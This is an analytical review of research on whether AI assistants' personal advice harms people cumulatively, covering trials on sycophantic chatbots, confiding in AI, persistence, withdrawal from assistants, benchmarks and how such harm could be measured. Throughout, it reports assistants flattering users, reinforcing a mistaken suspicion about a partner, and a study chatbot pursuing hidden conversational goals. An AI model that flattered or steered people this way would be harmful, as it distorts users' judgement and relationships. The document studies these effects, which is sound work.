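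Escalation within a conversation is the closest the December study comes to showing compounding, but it is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. One user may build up a theory about surveillance over fifty exchanges and drop it within days, while another may end their marriage after a conversation rated as stable, in which the assistant repeated the same verdict on their husband.

The 52 donated histories are a partial exception, because they follow the same people over time, some for years. They contain the questions those people asked, but not what they did with the answers or how their lives changed as a result. Someone who asked for more verdicts in 2026 than in 2024 may have been losing confidence in her own judgement, or she may have had a harder year.

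## What studies that follow people over time show

The compounding argument concerns how people change, so testing it requires observing the same people more than once. Several recent studies do this, and most are randomised trials. In these trials, people are assigned an assistant at random, so a difference between the groups at the end is probably due to the assistant. The trials described here are much shorter than Ana's year: all lasted less than two months, and some took less than an hour.

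Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the group with the higher average would outscore a random member of the other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. Most of the effects below are about this size or smaller.

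### Whether people act on the advice

Ana's trouble began when she sent the message, and other people also seem to act on what assistants tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that people did so without any gain in well-being. Participants had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships, according to *Tailored to you* (2026) by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues. Because these are people's own reports, someone who had already planned to call her sister might count the call as following advice. The lack of benefit also gives no support to the hope that good advice improves people's lives over time.

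In a trial at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. Participants became more willing to take its advice, by about 0.08 standard deviations per session. Because every participant used a chatbot, growing familiarity with the study could explain part of the rise.

Following advice is harmful only if the advice distorts something. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether flattering advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of a small sum to give to a stranger or how to divide money between savings and shares. Participants first said which way they leaned. They then made each decision either alone, after talking for a few minutes to a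 chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for a more sycophantic version. But the ordinary chatbot still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chatbot they ended up about one standard deviation apart, and talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. The more sycophantic version barely narrowed the gap, but didn't widen it. Before seeing the results, 82 per cent of 249 researchers had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would drive people apart.

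This is the best evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which flattery always hardens opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people take the useful information from an assistant's advice and allow for the amount of flattery they are used to. Their method also avoids the problem described earlier, in which two groups move in opposite directions and the changes cancel out in the average. It could still miss a minority whom flattery misleads badly.

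The result applies less well to Ana's quarrel. In the experiment, the chatbot had a complete, neutral description of the problem, so even a flattering chatbot could mention something the participant had overlooked. Ana's assistant had only her account of her partner. It could have suggested that he might have an innocent reason for cancelling, but it couldn't have told her about the extra shifts.

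Evidence on personal conflicts is mixed. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, those who had used the sycophantic one didn't blame the other person more and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Earlier experiments had found that people who used a sycophantic model were less willing to repair a conflict. But those experiments compared it with a model that was frank about the user's faults, so part of the difference may be because frankness encouraged people to make up. The studies also measured different outcomes, and someone can be unwilling to apologise without blaming the other person more.

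How much people like flattery also depends on what they compare it with. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic one. Both results make sense if people enjoy about as much validation as current assistants give.

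### Whether confiding in AI leads to more of it

There is better evidence that using an assistant for personal matters changes whom people want to confide in next. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) give a full analysis of the 28-day trial with 981 people mentioned earlier, which researchers ran with OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked for at least five minutes a day. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human, so they could choose both.

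| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

In the personal group, preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points and preference for humans fell by 10.3. Preferences hardly changed in the non-personal group. After the researchers adjusted for chance differences in the groups' starting preferences, people in the personal group had about three times the odds of choosing AI at the end as people in the non-personal group, and a little over half the odds of choosing a human. Among people who could talk about anything, the fall in preference for humans was too small to distinguish from the change in the non-personal group.

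A month of daily exposure to AI did not change the preferences of people who discussed non-personal topics. Shi and colleagues' shorter paper about the same trial is therefore too broad in describing path dependence as a feature of ordinary exposure to AI. But the group that could talk about anything is closest to ordinary use, and its preference for AI rose by 9.5 points. This can happen even to people who aren't looking for a confidant. Shi and colleagues point out that someone who asks for help with a tense email may end up venting about the colleague who will receive it.

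The trial has several weaknesses. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed enough of it to count, and people who talk to a chatbot every day for a month may be unusually open to it. There was no comparison group without AI, and the researchers didn't check whether the new preferences lasted. Most importantly, they recorded whom people said they would choose, not whom they confided in. Even in the personal group, 72 per cent said they would choose a human. The trial therefore supports the part of path dependence in which an early choice makes the same choice more attractive later, but it doesn't test whether returning to human confidants becomes harder.

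Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments on the effect of a single conversation. They asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger, but then assigned them to one or the other at random. After talking for five minutes, 70.1 per cent of those assigned to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those assigned to a person.

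Most of the change in preference was away from AI. According to the paper's counts, about 68 per cent of the people who talked to the AI had already wanted an AI, so their preference barely changed. Among those who talked to a stranger, the share wanting an AI fell from about 62 to 45.5 per cent. Participants mostly found the stranger less judgmental than they had feared. If friends have a similar effect, one dinner with someone who listened might shift Ana's preference towards people more than another evening with the assistant would shift it away.

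### Whether flattery changes other relationships

The trial closest to Ana's situation lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people, representative of American adults in age, gender and ethnicity, to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal problem with it in 12 sessions. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, so that uncritical approval could do some damage.

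Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot and to close friends or family. They preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Feeling understood by the chatbot seemed to explain much of this difference, but feeling more certain of their own views did not.

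These two groups didn't differ on the other three main outcomes: how well understood they felt by other humans, how willing they were to admit that they might be wrong, and how highly they rated themselves compared with the average person. They also didn't differ in how much time they spent with others or in mood. The effects on the main outcomes were no larger among people with weaker social networks, although one might expect them to be if isolation makes flattery more powerful.

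They were, however, slightly less satisfied with their social lives, with an average of 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an assistant that understands people effortlessly raises what they expect of everyone else. Of these trials, this one comes closest to showing a change in standards, the last premise of the argument. If Ana's friends start to seem like hard work because the assistant is so easy to talk to, seeing less of them will feel like an improvement. But the researchers treated satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and their explanation rests on correlations between the ratings, which are weaker evidence than differences between randomly assigned groups.

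A separate experiment with 592 people suggests how flattery might also make people less likely to have their mistakes corrected by others. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (0.26). Someone who feels this way may not call a friend who would have disagreed. The experiment didn't measure whether participants went on to contact their friends.

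Akbulut and colleagues also found that after five days, people who had used an ordinary chatbot, or one that remembered their earlier conversations, were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before. People whose chatbot worked from a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand showed no such fall with friends and experts. One interpretation the researchers offer is that this chatbot may have felt more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person. The study had no comparison group that used no AI, so it is hard to know how much of the change the chatbots caused.

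### Plans, persistence and self-trust

Advice could also change how firmly people hold their own plans. In a ten-day trial by Serena Soh and colleagues, young adults worked through four exercises about their careers. Some did so in conversation with an AI agent based on GPT-4o, while others answered nearly the same questions on a form. Among the 224 people who completed the trial in the larger of two samples, those who had talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans, by 0.05 to 0.07 on a standardised scale, and slightly more doubtful. They also reported a slightly weaker sense of purpose in life. But they were more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring more widely.

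The programme was meant to help people commit to a path, so its designers would count this as a poor result. But a 25-year-old who is less sure about accountancy after ten days of reflection may have noticed something true. People can be committed to a path that isn't authentically their own, as the deferential wife is. We can't tell whether the agent distorted these people's judgement or gave them an honest doubt without knowing what made them doubtful.

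Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, looked for the answer in the transcripts. The agent had instructions to challenge people gently and not be overly agreeable, but it praised or reassured them in about half of its turns and challenged them in about 1 per cent, so its objections can't have caused many of their doubts. It also kept asking them to decide, whereas the form asked for each decision once and accepted whatever people wrote. When one participant wanted to combine two strategies, for example, the agent said this made sense and then asked them to pick one.

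Participants who faced more of these demands finished the trial more doubtful, while the amount of flattery was not linked to any outcome. This makes pressure seem a more likely explanation than it did before, and honest doubt a less likely one. However, the analysis covers only 107 people, and the agent asked again when people hesitated. The most doubtful participants may therefore have received the most demands without being affected by them.

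The evidence on persistence is stronger but further from personal life. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of problems, some with help from an AI assistant and some without, then removed the assistant and gave everyone three more. People could skip a problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

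| Final problems, without AI | Solved: AI group, others | Skipped: AI group, others |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, 585 people | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The differences in skipping are 0.27, 0.10 and 0.42 standard deviations, and the 0.10 difference is not statistically significant. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because it excluded people who couldn't solve enough of the early problems, and weaker participants with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. The second experiment tested everyone before anyone had the assistant, and the effect was smaller. In that experiment, the decline occurred mainly among the 61 per cent who said they had used the AI to get answers directly. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. But participants chose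 how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. If the same thing happened with quarrels, which nobody has tested, Ana might give up sooner on a difficult conversation with her manager. Each experiment lasted only about 15 minutes, and participants started the final problems immediately after losing the assistant, so their persistence might have returned by the next morning.

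The results on self-trust mostly show no effect. Akbulut and colleagues found that, over five days, personalising a chatbot from memory or a questionnaire had no effect on self-efficacy, people's general confidence that they can cope. It also didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot, accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test, or regret more of what they had shared or decided. Because the study compared personalised chatbots with ordinary ones, it can't show how using a chatbot at all affects self-efficacy.

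The null results still count against one part of Ana's story, in which the assistant's saved note about a manipulative man shaped its advice about her manager. If memory alone made assistants much more influential, the trial might have shown some sign of it within a week. But the chatbots in the trial used what participants had told them and had no instructions to speculate further, whereas Ana's assistant had saved a false conclusion that it drew itself.

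In a smaller study, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion chatbot the researchers had built. Participants didn't know at first that it had goals for each conversation. They said control of the conversations shifted from turn to turn, with the chatbot sometimes pressing a subject and the person sometimes refusing it. When the researchers revealed the chatbot's strategies, some participants felt empowered and others felt disenchanted. This is something like Christman's test, which depends on how people would react if they knew how an influence had worked on them. But these participants were judging a chatbot, and nobody asked them to reconsider a value they had acquired from it.

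### Whether the effects grow

If distortions compound, a trial should find bigger differences between groups in its last week than in its first. Growing differences wouldn't prove compounding, because distortions that simply add up would also produce them, but if the differences don't grow, the trial gives no sign of either.

An earlier experiment, reported by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot in *Nature Human Behaviour* in December 2024, shows that a small bias can grow as it passes between people and machines. An algorithm trained on the responses of people who were slightly biased towards judging faces as sad became more biased than they were. Other people who then worked with the algorithm came to share more of its bias. These were quick judgements about pictures, with no friends or consequences to correct them, so they are very different from a belief about a partner.

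The newer trials had mixed results. In the three-week trial, the shift towards the sycophantic chatbot appeared early and persisted. People felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling rose faster than with the neutral chatbot. Most of their other ratings after each session stayed flat or fell slightly. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend over ten decisions, but these took only an hour, which is very little time for a trend to develop. In the five-day trial, closeness, readiness to take advice and the amount of personal information people shared all rose from day to day.

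An early shift that then holds steady fits the cases in the gap formula where correction keeps up and the gap levels off. But it is weak evidence against long-term growth, because the formula's runaway case also looked much like simple adding up at first. Three weeks may also be too short for changes to appear outside the conversations, where much of the feedback occurs according to the argument.

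### What happens when people stop

Researchers can also study the effects of assistants by taking them away. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and paid them to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services. Eighty-four per cent of the participants said they used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, so most were not looking for company.

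Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also reported more social support, saw others in person more often and spent no less time working. The daily difference in time spent socialising grew over the fortnight. The group's mood and general well-being didn't change measurably, and 42 per cent of those who described their social lives afterwards reported little or no difference.

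This can be consistent with the 28-day trial, in which non-personal conversations did not change people's preferences, because someone can see fewer people and still want to confide in them just as much. Some of Zhao and colleagues' participants began asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues instead of using an AI. Small requests like these keep people in touch. If Ana asks the assistant how to fix a leaking tap instead of ringing her brother, she misses a conversation in which he might have asked how things were going at home.

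Two weeks after the trial ended, 442 people answered a further survey. The fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. It also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each, though neither difference had been significant at the end of the trial. The survey measured autonomy as a feeling of acting by choice, so the result can't show whether anyone's values had become more their own. The fourteen-day group also said they were using AI less than the one-day group, but the usage records that some people shared showed no significant difference.

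One reason to be cautious about an effect this small is that everyone knew which group they were in, and someone who has given up AI for a fortnight may expect to feel more sociable. Another is that the groups dropped out at different rates. In the fourteen-day group, 86 per cent completed the final survey of the fortnight, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group, probably because they could earn a bonus of $80 for complying, against $5.71 in the one-day group. If the people who dropped out of the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would make abstinence look more beneficial than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for missing answers and got similar results, but no adjustment can establish how the missing people felt.

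Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while the number of minutes they used it each day made no difference. This would fit with people gradually making assistants part of their routines. But people weren't randomly assigned to open accounts early, so long-standing users may differ from newer ones in other ways.

AI can also make people less lonely. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being app called Flourish among students, found small improvements in loneliness (about 0.03 standard deviations) and belonging (about 0.04). Because Flourish was designed to improve well-being, the result is weak evidence about general-purpose assistants, but it does count against the idea that talking to an AI inevitably isolates people.

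On the question of compounding, it is encouraging that contact with other people recovered quickly when Zhao and colleagues' participants lost access to the assistant. But those participants had someone to call. A person in Ana's position by December, in a new city and out of touch with most of her friends, might have been bored for two weeks without getting back in touch with anyone.

### The links without evidence

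Several of the links have some support individually. People report following an assistant's advice, and talking to one about personal matters makes them more willing to do so again. Everyday use seems to displace a little contact with other people. The evidence that people's standards shift is only indirect, and the best test of whether advice drives people towards extremes found the opposite.

No trial has shown that an assistant's advice changed the circumstances of someone's life, such as their marriage, job, home or circle of friends, and that the new circumstances distorted their later judgements. The argument depends most on this link, but the trials were never likely to detect it. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 2 per cent of people separate from a partner in any year. Among 1,364 people followed for three weeks, one would expect one or two separations across all groups. Even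 if an assistant doubled that rate, the increase would be impossible to tell from chance.

The null results have the same limitation. Finding no change in the time people spend with others over three weeks is reassuring, but only about those three weeks. The average also doesn't show what happens to the few who send an ultimatum during that time.

The studies also tested the links on different people. Participants in one trial followed advice, and participants in another came to prefer confiding in AI, but nobody knows how often both happen to the same person. For a year like Ana's to happen, one person has to go through the whole sequence, with each step making the next more likely. No study so far has observed that whole sequence, or lasted long enough to include both the message in January and the conversation about her manager in June.

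## How the accumulated harm could be measured

Over the year, Ana had several hundred conversations, went through a separation, moved and changed her mind. Whether the year looks harmful depends on what a researcher counts, whose values they judge it by and what they compare it with.

Work on these choices has barely begun. In *Beyond Feeling Better*, Wang, Young and colleagues (2026) coded the titles and abstracts of 91 randomly sampled papers on chatbots for emotional support and related uses. None measured changes in users' own abilities, such as coping or making decisions, and none followed users over time. Abstracts omit some details of studies, and psychologists have run trials lasting weeks, as the previous section described. But the people who build these systems seem to have few ways to measure harm that develops over a year.

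### Counting conversations or people

In the December 2025 sample, 0.076 per cent of conversations had severe reality distortion potential. Suppose 1,000 people each have 300 conversations a year. At that rate, 228 of their 300,000 conversations would be severe, but the rate doesn't show how many people had them. Two very different patterns fit it:

| | Spread at random | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
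| People with at least one severe conversation | About 204 | 8 |
| Severe conversations for each of them | One for 182 people, two for 21, more for one or two | 28 or 29 |
| Share of all conversations | 0.076% | 0.076% |

In the random case, each person has a 79.6 per cent chance of getting through the year without a severe conversation (0.99924 to the power of 300), so about 204 of the 1,000 people have at least one. Most of them have exactly one, with no earlier severe conversation for it to build on, so only the concentrated case looks like compounding.

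Even that case is ambiguous, because those eight people might have held the same false belief all year, with the assistant confirming it every fortnight but never making it worse. The dates of the conversations would help. If the severe conversations become more frequent towards December, or a belief about a neighbour grows to include an employer, the harm is more likely to have compounded, though a worsening illness could produce the same pattern.

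Random rating errors scatter across users and make concentrated harm look more widespread than it is. Consistent errors make harm look more concentrated, because they can fall repeatedly on the same user. For example, a rating model that mistakes fiction for delusion might flag one novelist thirty times.

Timing also affects how serious a pattern is. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, imagine a user who mentions signs of poor mental health ten times. Ten mentions in a single conversation may be curiosity, but one a week for ten weeks is more worrying, even though the amount of text is about the same.

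Ana might not appear in the table at all, because most of her conversations were mild and the most damaging one could have been mild too. For her, it makes more sense to measure a person over time, including what changed in that person's life. Wang and colleagues suggest one such measure, the share of emotional episodes that someone takes to an AI instead of managing alone or turning to other people. If Ana takes two of ten upsets to the assistant in January and eight of ten in December, her share rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Chat records show only the upsets she took to the assistant, so she would have to report the rest herself. A high share isn't necessarily harmful, since someone who used to have nobody to talk to might be glad of the assistant.

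### Whose values set the standard

Suppose Ana cares about two things, closeness to other people and independence, and rates her life on each from 0 to 10. In January closeness makes up 70 per cent of what matters to her, but by December it makes up only 20 per cent.

| | Life in January | Life in December |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 8 | 3 |
| Independence | 4 | 9 |
| Overall, by her January values | 6.8 | 4.8 |
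| Overall, by her December values | 4.8 | 7.8 |

Judged by her January values, her life got 2 points worse, but judged by her December values, it got 3 points better. If she had rated her satisfaction in an ordinary survey both times, her answers would show a modest improvement, from 6.8 to 7.8, because she would have used a different standard each time.

Using Ana's January values would expose the loss, but the same method would misjudge people who change for good reasons. Ben wanted above all to keep his relationship, until the bank statements showed that his partner had been lying to him. Leaving was a disaster by his earlier standard. A researcher could partly correct this by asking what he would have wanted in January if he had known about the debt. The same question is useful for Ana, who would probably have wanted to stay if she had known about the extra shifts. The question doesn't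 help with parents who once dreaded having children, because no fact they could have looked up beforehand explains why they feel differently now.

Using December values gives the right result for Ben and respects what people currently think. But this method can't detect a distortion that has changed the person's standards, so Ana's year counts as a success.

At its best, asking people to reflect later comes close to Christman's test. Ana might reread the conversations three years later and say whether she still accepts how she changed. This method is slow, and the answer may depend on when somebody asks. For example, Ben could be lonely in the year after he leaves and wish he had never opened the statements, though leaving was a sound decision.

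Since no baseline works for everyone, a study would do best to record all of them and look most closely at the people for whom they give different results. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* recommends that researchers specify which changes would count as adverse and why, along with possible benefits. If they do this before collecting data, they can't later pick the baseline that gives the most striking result.

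### Compared with what?

An assistant causes only the harm that would not have happened without it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the gap between Ana's life and her values is 10 at the end of the year. It might have been 5 if she had asked nobody, 8 if she had used a search engine and 12 if she had confided in a friend who always took her side. The assistant's contribution is 5, 2 or −2, depending on which alternative it is compared with.

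All three alternatives are realistic. With nobody to ask, Ana would have had to sleep on it. A search engine would have given her a list of signs of manipulation, some of them general enough to fit any man who cancels plans, but it wouldn't have written the message. A friend might have been more partisan than the assistant, but might also have known about the extra shifts.

The right comparison depends on the decision the measurement is meant to inform. Someone deciding whether to ask an assistant about a quarrel needs to compare it with their own alternatives, which may be poor. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to compare those versions. That comparison is the easiest to run, because researchers can change one response style or memory setting and keep everything else the same.

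Comparing heavy users with light users is easier than running a trial, but it can't replace one. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, an updated report on the four-week trial with OpenAI found that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, while people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The trial did not randomly assign the amount of use, so people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

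### Why complaints can fall while harm rises

Regret is the most natural sign that something went wrong, and the December study relied heavily on it to identify distorted actions. But regret appears in the record only if people notice the problem and tell the assistant about it.

Suppose an assistant distorts important decisions for 100 users. Half of them eventually notice, and a tenth of those report it, so the developer receives five complaints. The next version is more persuasive and distorts decisions for 200 users, but only a tenth notice. A tenth of those report it, so the developer receives two complaints. Harm has doubled while complaints have fallen by more than half, so a developer who tracked only complaints would conclude that the new version was safer.

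Interviews solve only part of this. Even if an interviewer reached everyone, and everyone who had noticed the harm was candid, the count would be 50 for the first version and 20 for the second, so the second would still look better despite being more harmful. Ana is content, and only new information, such as her partner's account of January, might lead her to feel regret.

Regret can also produce false positives. People regret sound decisions that turned out badly, and many people miss a partner they were right to leave. Some users said "it wasn't me" about messages the assistant had drafted. Such a remark is better evidence than "I wish I hadn't", because it concerns whether the action was the person's own.

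### What each instrument would show

Sharma and colleagues call for interviews, analysis of many sessions with the same person, and randomised trials. The table adds other instruments and applies each to Ana.

| Instrument | What it could show | What it would miss | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked conversations | A suspicion spreading from her partner to her manager | What happened between conversations, and her partner's side | Very high, including for people she discusses |
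| Values and goals written down in January | That she once prized talking things through | Whether she had good reasons to change | Moderate |
| Follow-up interviews | Why she acted, and how she reacts to the record | Distortions she still believes | Moderate to high |
| Reports by friends | Withdrawal or suspicion that she hasn't noticed | Whatever she hides from them | High, because others discuss her |
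| Withdrawal trial | What recovers without the assistant | Losses that don't reverse | Low to moderate |
| Benchmark of assistants | How an assistant tends to answer | Any effect on Ana | None, with invented users |
| Usage dashboard | How often she uses it, when and for what | Effects on the rest of her life | Low, if only she sees it |

Linked conversations come closest to recording how harm accumulates, but companies hold most of them. Mitchell and colleagues describe schemes through which people donate their chats, and privacy techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before anyone collects it. Analysts can then estimate totals even though no individual record is reliable. This could help estimate how many users fit a pattern, but the noise would hide each person's path over time, which researchers need to follow to study how harm compounds.

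Software can also estimate psychological states from what people write, without a questionnaire. Mitchell and colleagues regard such scores as weak approximations, and warn that a person who never mentions a symptom may still have it. Existing value scales could miss what changed for Ana, because they measure broad principles such as openness to change. She might give the same answers in January and December even though she had stopped talking things through with anyone.

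Her friends can notice what she doesn't, but the researchers need to choose them early. If the researchers wait until December to ask her for the names of two people who know her well, she will name people she hasn't dropped. Her former partner could tell them more but may have a motive to be unkind.

Withdrawal trials have a similar limitation because they measure only the harm that is still reversible. If Ana gave up the assistant for two weeks in December and nothing changed, the assistant might have done her no harm, or the harm might be a separation that two weeks can't undo.

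### Testing the assistant instead of the person

Benchmarks avoid most of these difficulties because they don't use human participants. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they expect to support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future through action. One model wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour, and another scored the replies by deducting points for faults on a list.

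| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% |

Several of these behaviours could have helped Ana in January. An assistant that asked clarifying questions might have learnt how little she knew about why her partner cancelled. On important decisions, the typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent for their handling of important decisions and xAI's averaged 17.8 per cent, but Anthropic's models did worst at avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1 per cent. A single overall score would not show these differences.

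The scores also rest on debatable judgements about what supports agency. The tests of value manipulation checked whether the model respected eccentric values, such as a strong preference for palindromes, which were chosen to avoid triggering safety filters. An assistant could pass these tests and still talk Ana out of compromise. When 468 people rated a subset of the replies, the scoring model agreed moderately well with their average (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Individual raters agreed less well with the average of the other raters (0.32). The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a panel of raters, but the raters disagree widely about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the results as a leaderboard or a target. The models they tested are also now more than a year old.

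The main weakness of these tests for measuring accumulated harm is that each one is a single message. A benchmark can include conversation history, however. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) had simulated users confide in models to different degrees, then compared the models' replies to matched messages. The replies varied with the earlier conversation, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of things. The difference depended more on how much vulnerable disclosure had built up than on any single intimate moment, and it persisted for several turns after the conversation returned to lighter subjects.

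These were single conversations with invented people, but the method could also provide a simple test for longer periods. Researchers could put Ana's June question about her manager to the assistant many times, half the time with the saved note about a manipulative man and half the time without it. If the assistant mentions a familiar pattern much more often with the note, then the note is causing the difference. In the gap formula, this would measure the part of the feedback that runs through the assistant's memory, without following anyone for a year. Researchers would still need to study real people to measure the part that runs through lost friends.

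### Showing people their own record

In July 2026 Anthropic released a test version of Reflect, a dashboard that shows people how they use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), users can see their main topics and habits from up to the past year. Reflect also displays questions, such as which tasks users would rather keep doing without Claude, even where Claude would be quicker. Users can set quiet hours or break reminders, and can dismiss both.

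Cheng and colleagues found from donated chat histories that people often misjudge their own habits, so a chart of Ana's use over the year could have helped her. It might have shown that she was opening the assistant late at night far more often in November than in February.

But Reflect would probably not have shown her how often she asked about other people's motives. According to Anthropic's help page, *See your monthly recap*, the feature never gives counts or percentages for sensitive or distressing topics and never opens its summary with those topics. It also skips some conversations, including those in incognito mode. These limits are considerate, because few people want a cheerful summary of their distress, but they remove the figures that would reveal a pattern like Ana's.

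Claude also writes the summary, which may contain mistakes. If Claude has misread Ana's partner all year, its summary could repeat the misreading. Reflect works only when the assistant's memory is on, so someone who turned memory off to avoid being typecast would also lose the dashboard. Anthropic uses the insights for nothing else, which protects users but means researchers learn nothing from them.

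### A trial large enough to find out

The strongest test would be a year-long trial. Suppose that 1 per cent of people a year lose touch with their values as badly as Ana did even without AI advice, and 2 per cent do so with it. Both rates are invented. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

people per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

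Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 comes from the usual conventions of a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the result is 7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 people per group. The expected number of serious losses would be about 23 in one group and 46 in the other. Researchers would need to recruit about 2,900 people per group to allow for a fifth dropping out.

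That is large but feasible. Less convenient assumptions make the number grow quickly:

| Assumption | Rates the study would record | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| A quarter of the no-advice group uses AI advice anyway | 1.25% and 2% | 4,500 |
| AI advice adds half as much risk | 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
| The measure misses a fifth of losses and wrongly reports one in 5% of everyone else | 5.75% and 6.5% | 16,000 |

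The last row is the most discouraging because, when a loss is rare, most of the cases a test detects are mistakes, even if it wrongly identifies a loss in only 5 per cent of unaffected people. Researchers would therefore gain more from a better way to recognise a loss than from a few thousand extra participants.

The study could recruit people who already bring personal problems to an assistant. At the start, participants would write down what they value and what they would count as their life going wrong, and name two people who know them well. Half of them, chosen at random, would stop asking AI for personal advice but keep using it for other things, and the rest would carry on as usual. Every three months, all participants would report changes in their relationships, work, home and friendships.

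At the end of the year, judges who didn't know which group each participant was in would decide whether that participant had suffered a serious loss. They would use the statement from the start, the changes since then, and interviews with the participant and the two friends. They could not use the conversations with the assistant, because only one group would have a full year of them. Researchers could study those conversations afterwards to find out how the losses came about.

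A higher rate of loss in the advice group would show that AI advice caused harm, but not that the harm compounded. To test for compounding, the researchers could tell half of the advice group to stop after six months, then regularly measure the gap between how everyone lives and what they value. If the gap shrinks in those who stopped, ordinary correction outweighs the lasting harm. If it keeps widening compared with people who never had the advice, something outside the assistant must be widening it, such as the loss of friends.

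The cost of a year-long trial is an obstacle, though perhaps not a decisive one. In the trial that paid people to give up AI assistants, participants could earn an $80 bonus for a fortnight. At that rate, a year would cost $2,080 a person, or about $4.8 million for a group of 2,300, although giving up only personal advice might be easier and cheaper. Keeping the results relevant is harder, because developers replace their models within months. By the time the study was published, people might no longer be using the assistant it tested.

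### From incidents to a course of conduct

Domestic-abuse law has faced a similar counting problem, because an offence defined by a single act, such as assault, does not cover coercive control. *Controlling Coercive Behaviour* (2021) traces the change in English law to March 2013, when the government redefined domestic violence to include "any incident or pattern" of incidents. Parliament created a matching offence two years later. The *Controlling or coercive behaviour statutory guidance* describes this offence as closing a gap in the law around patterns of behaviour in continuing relationships.

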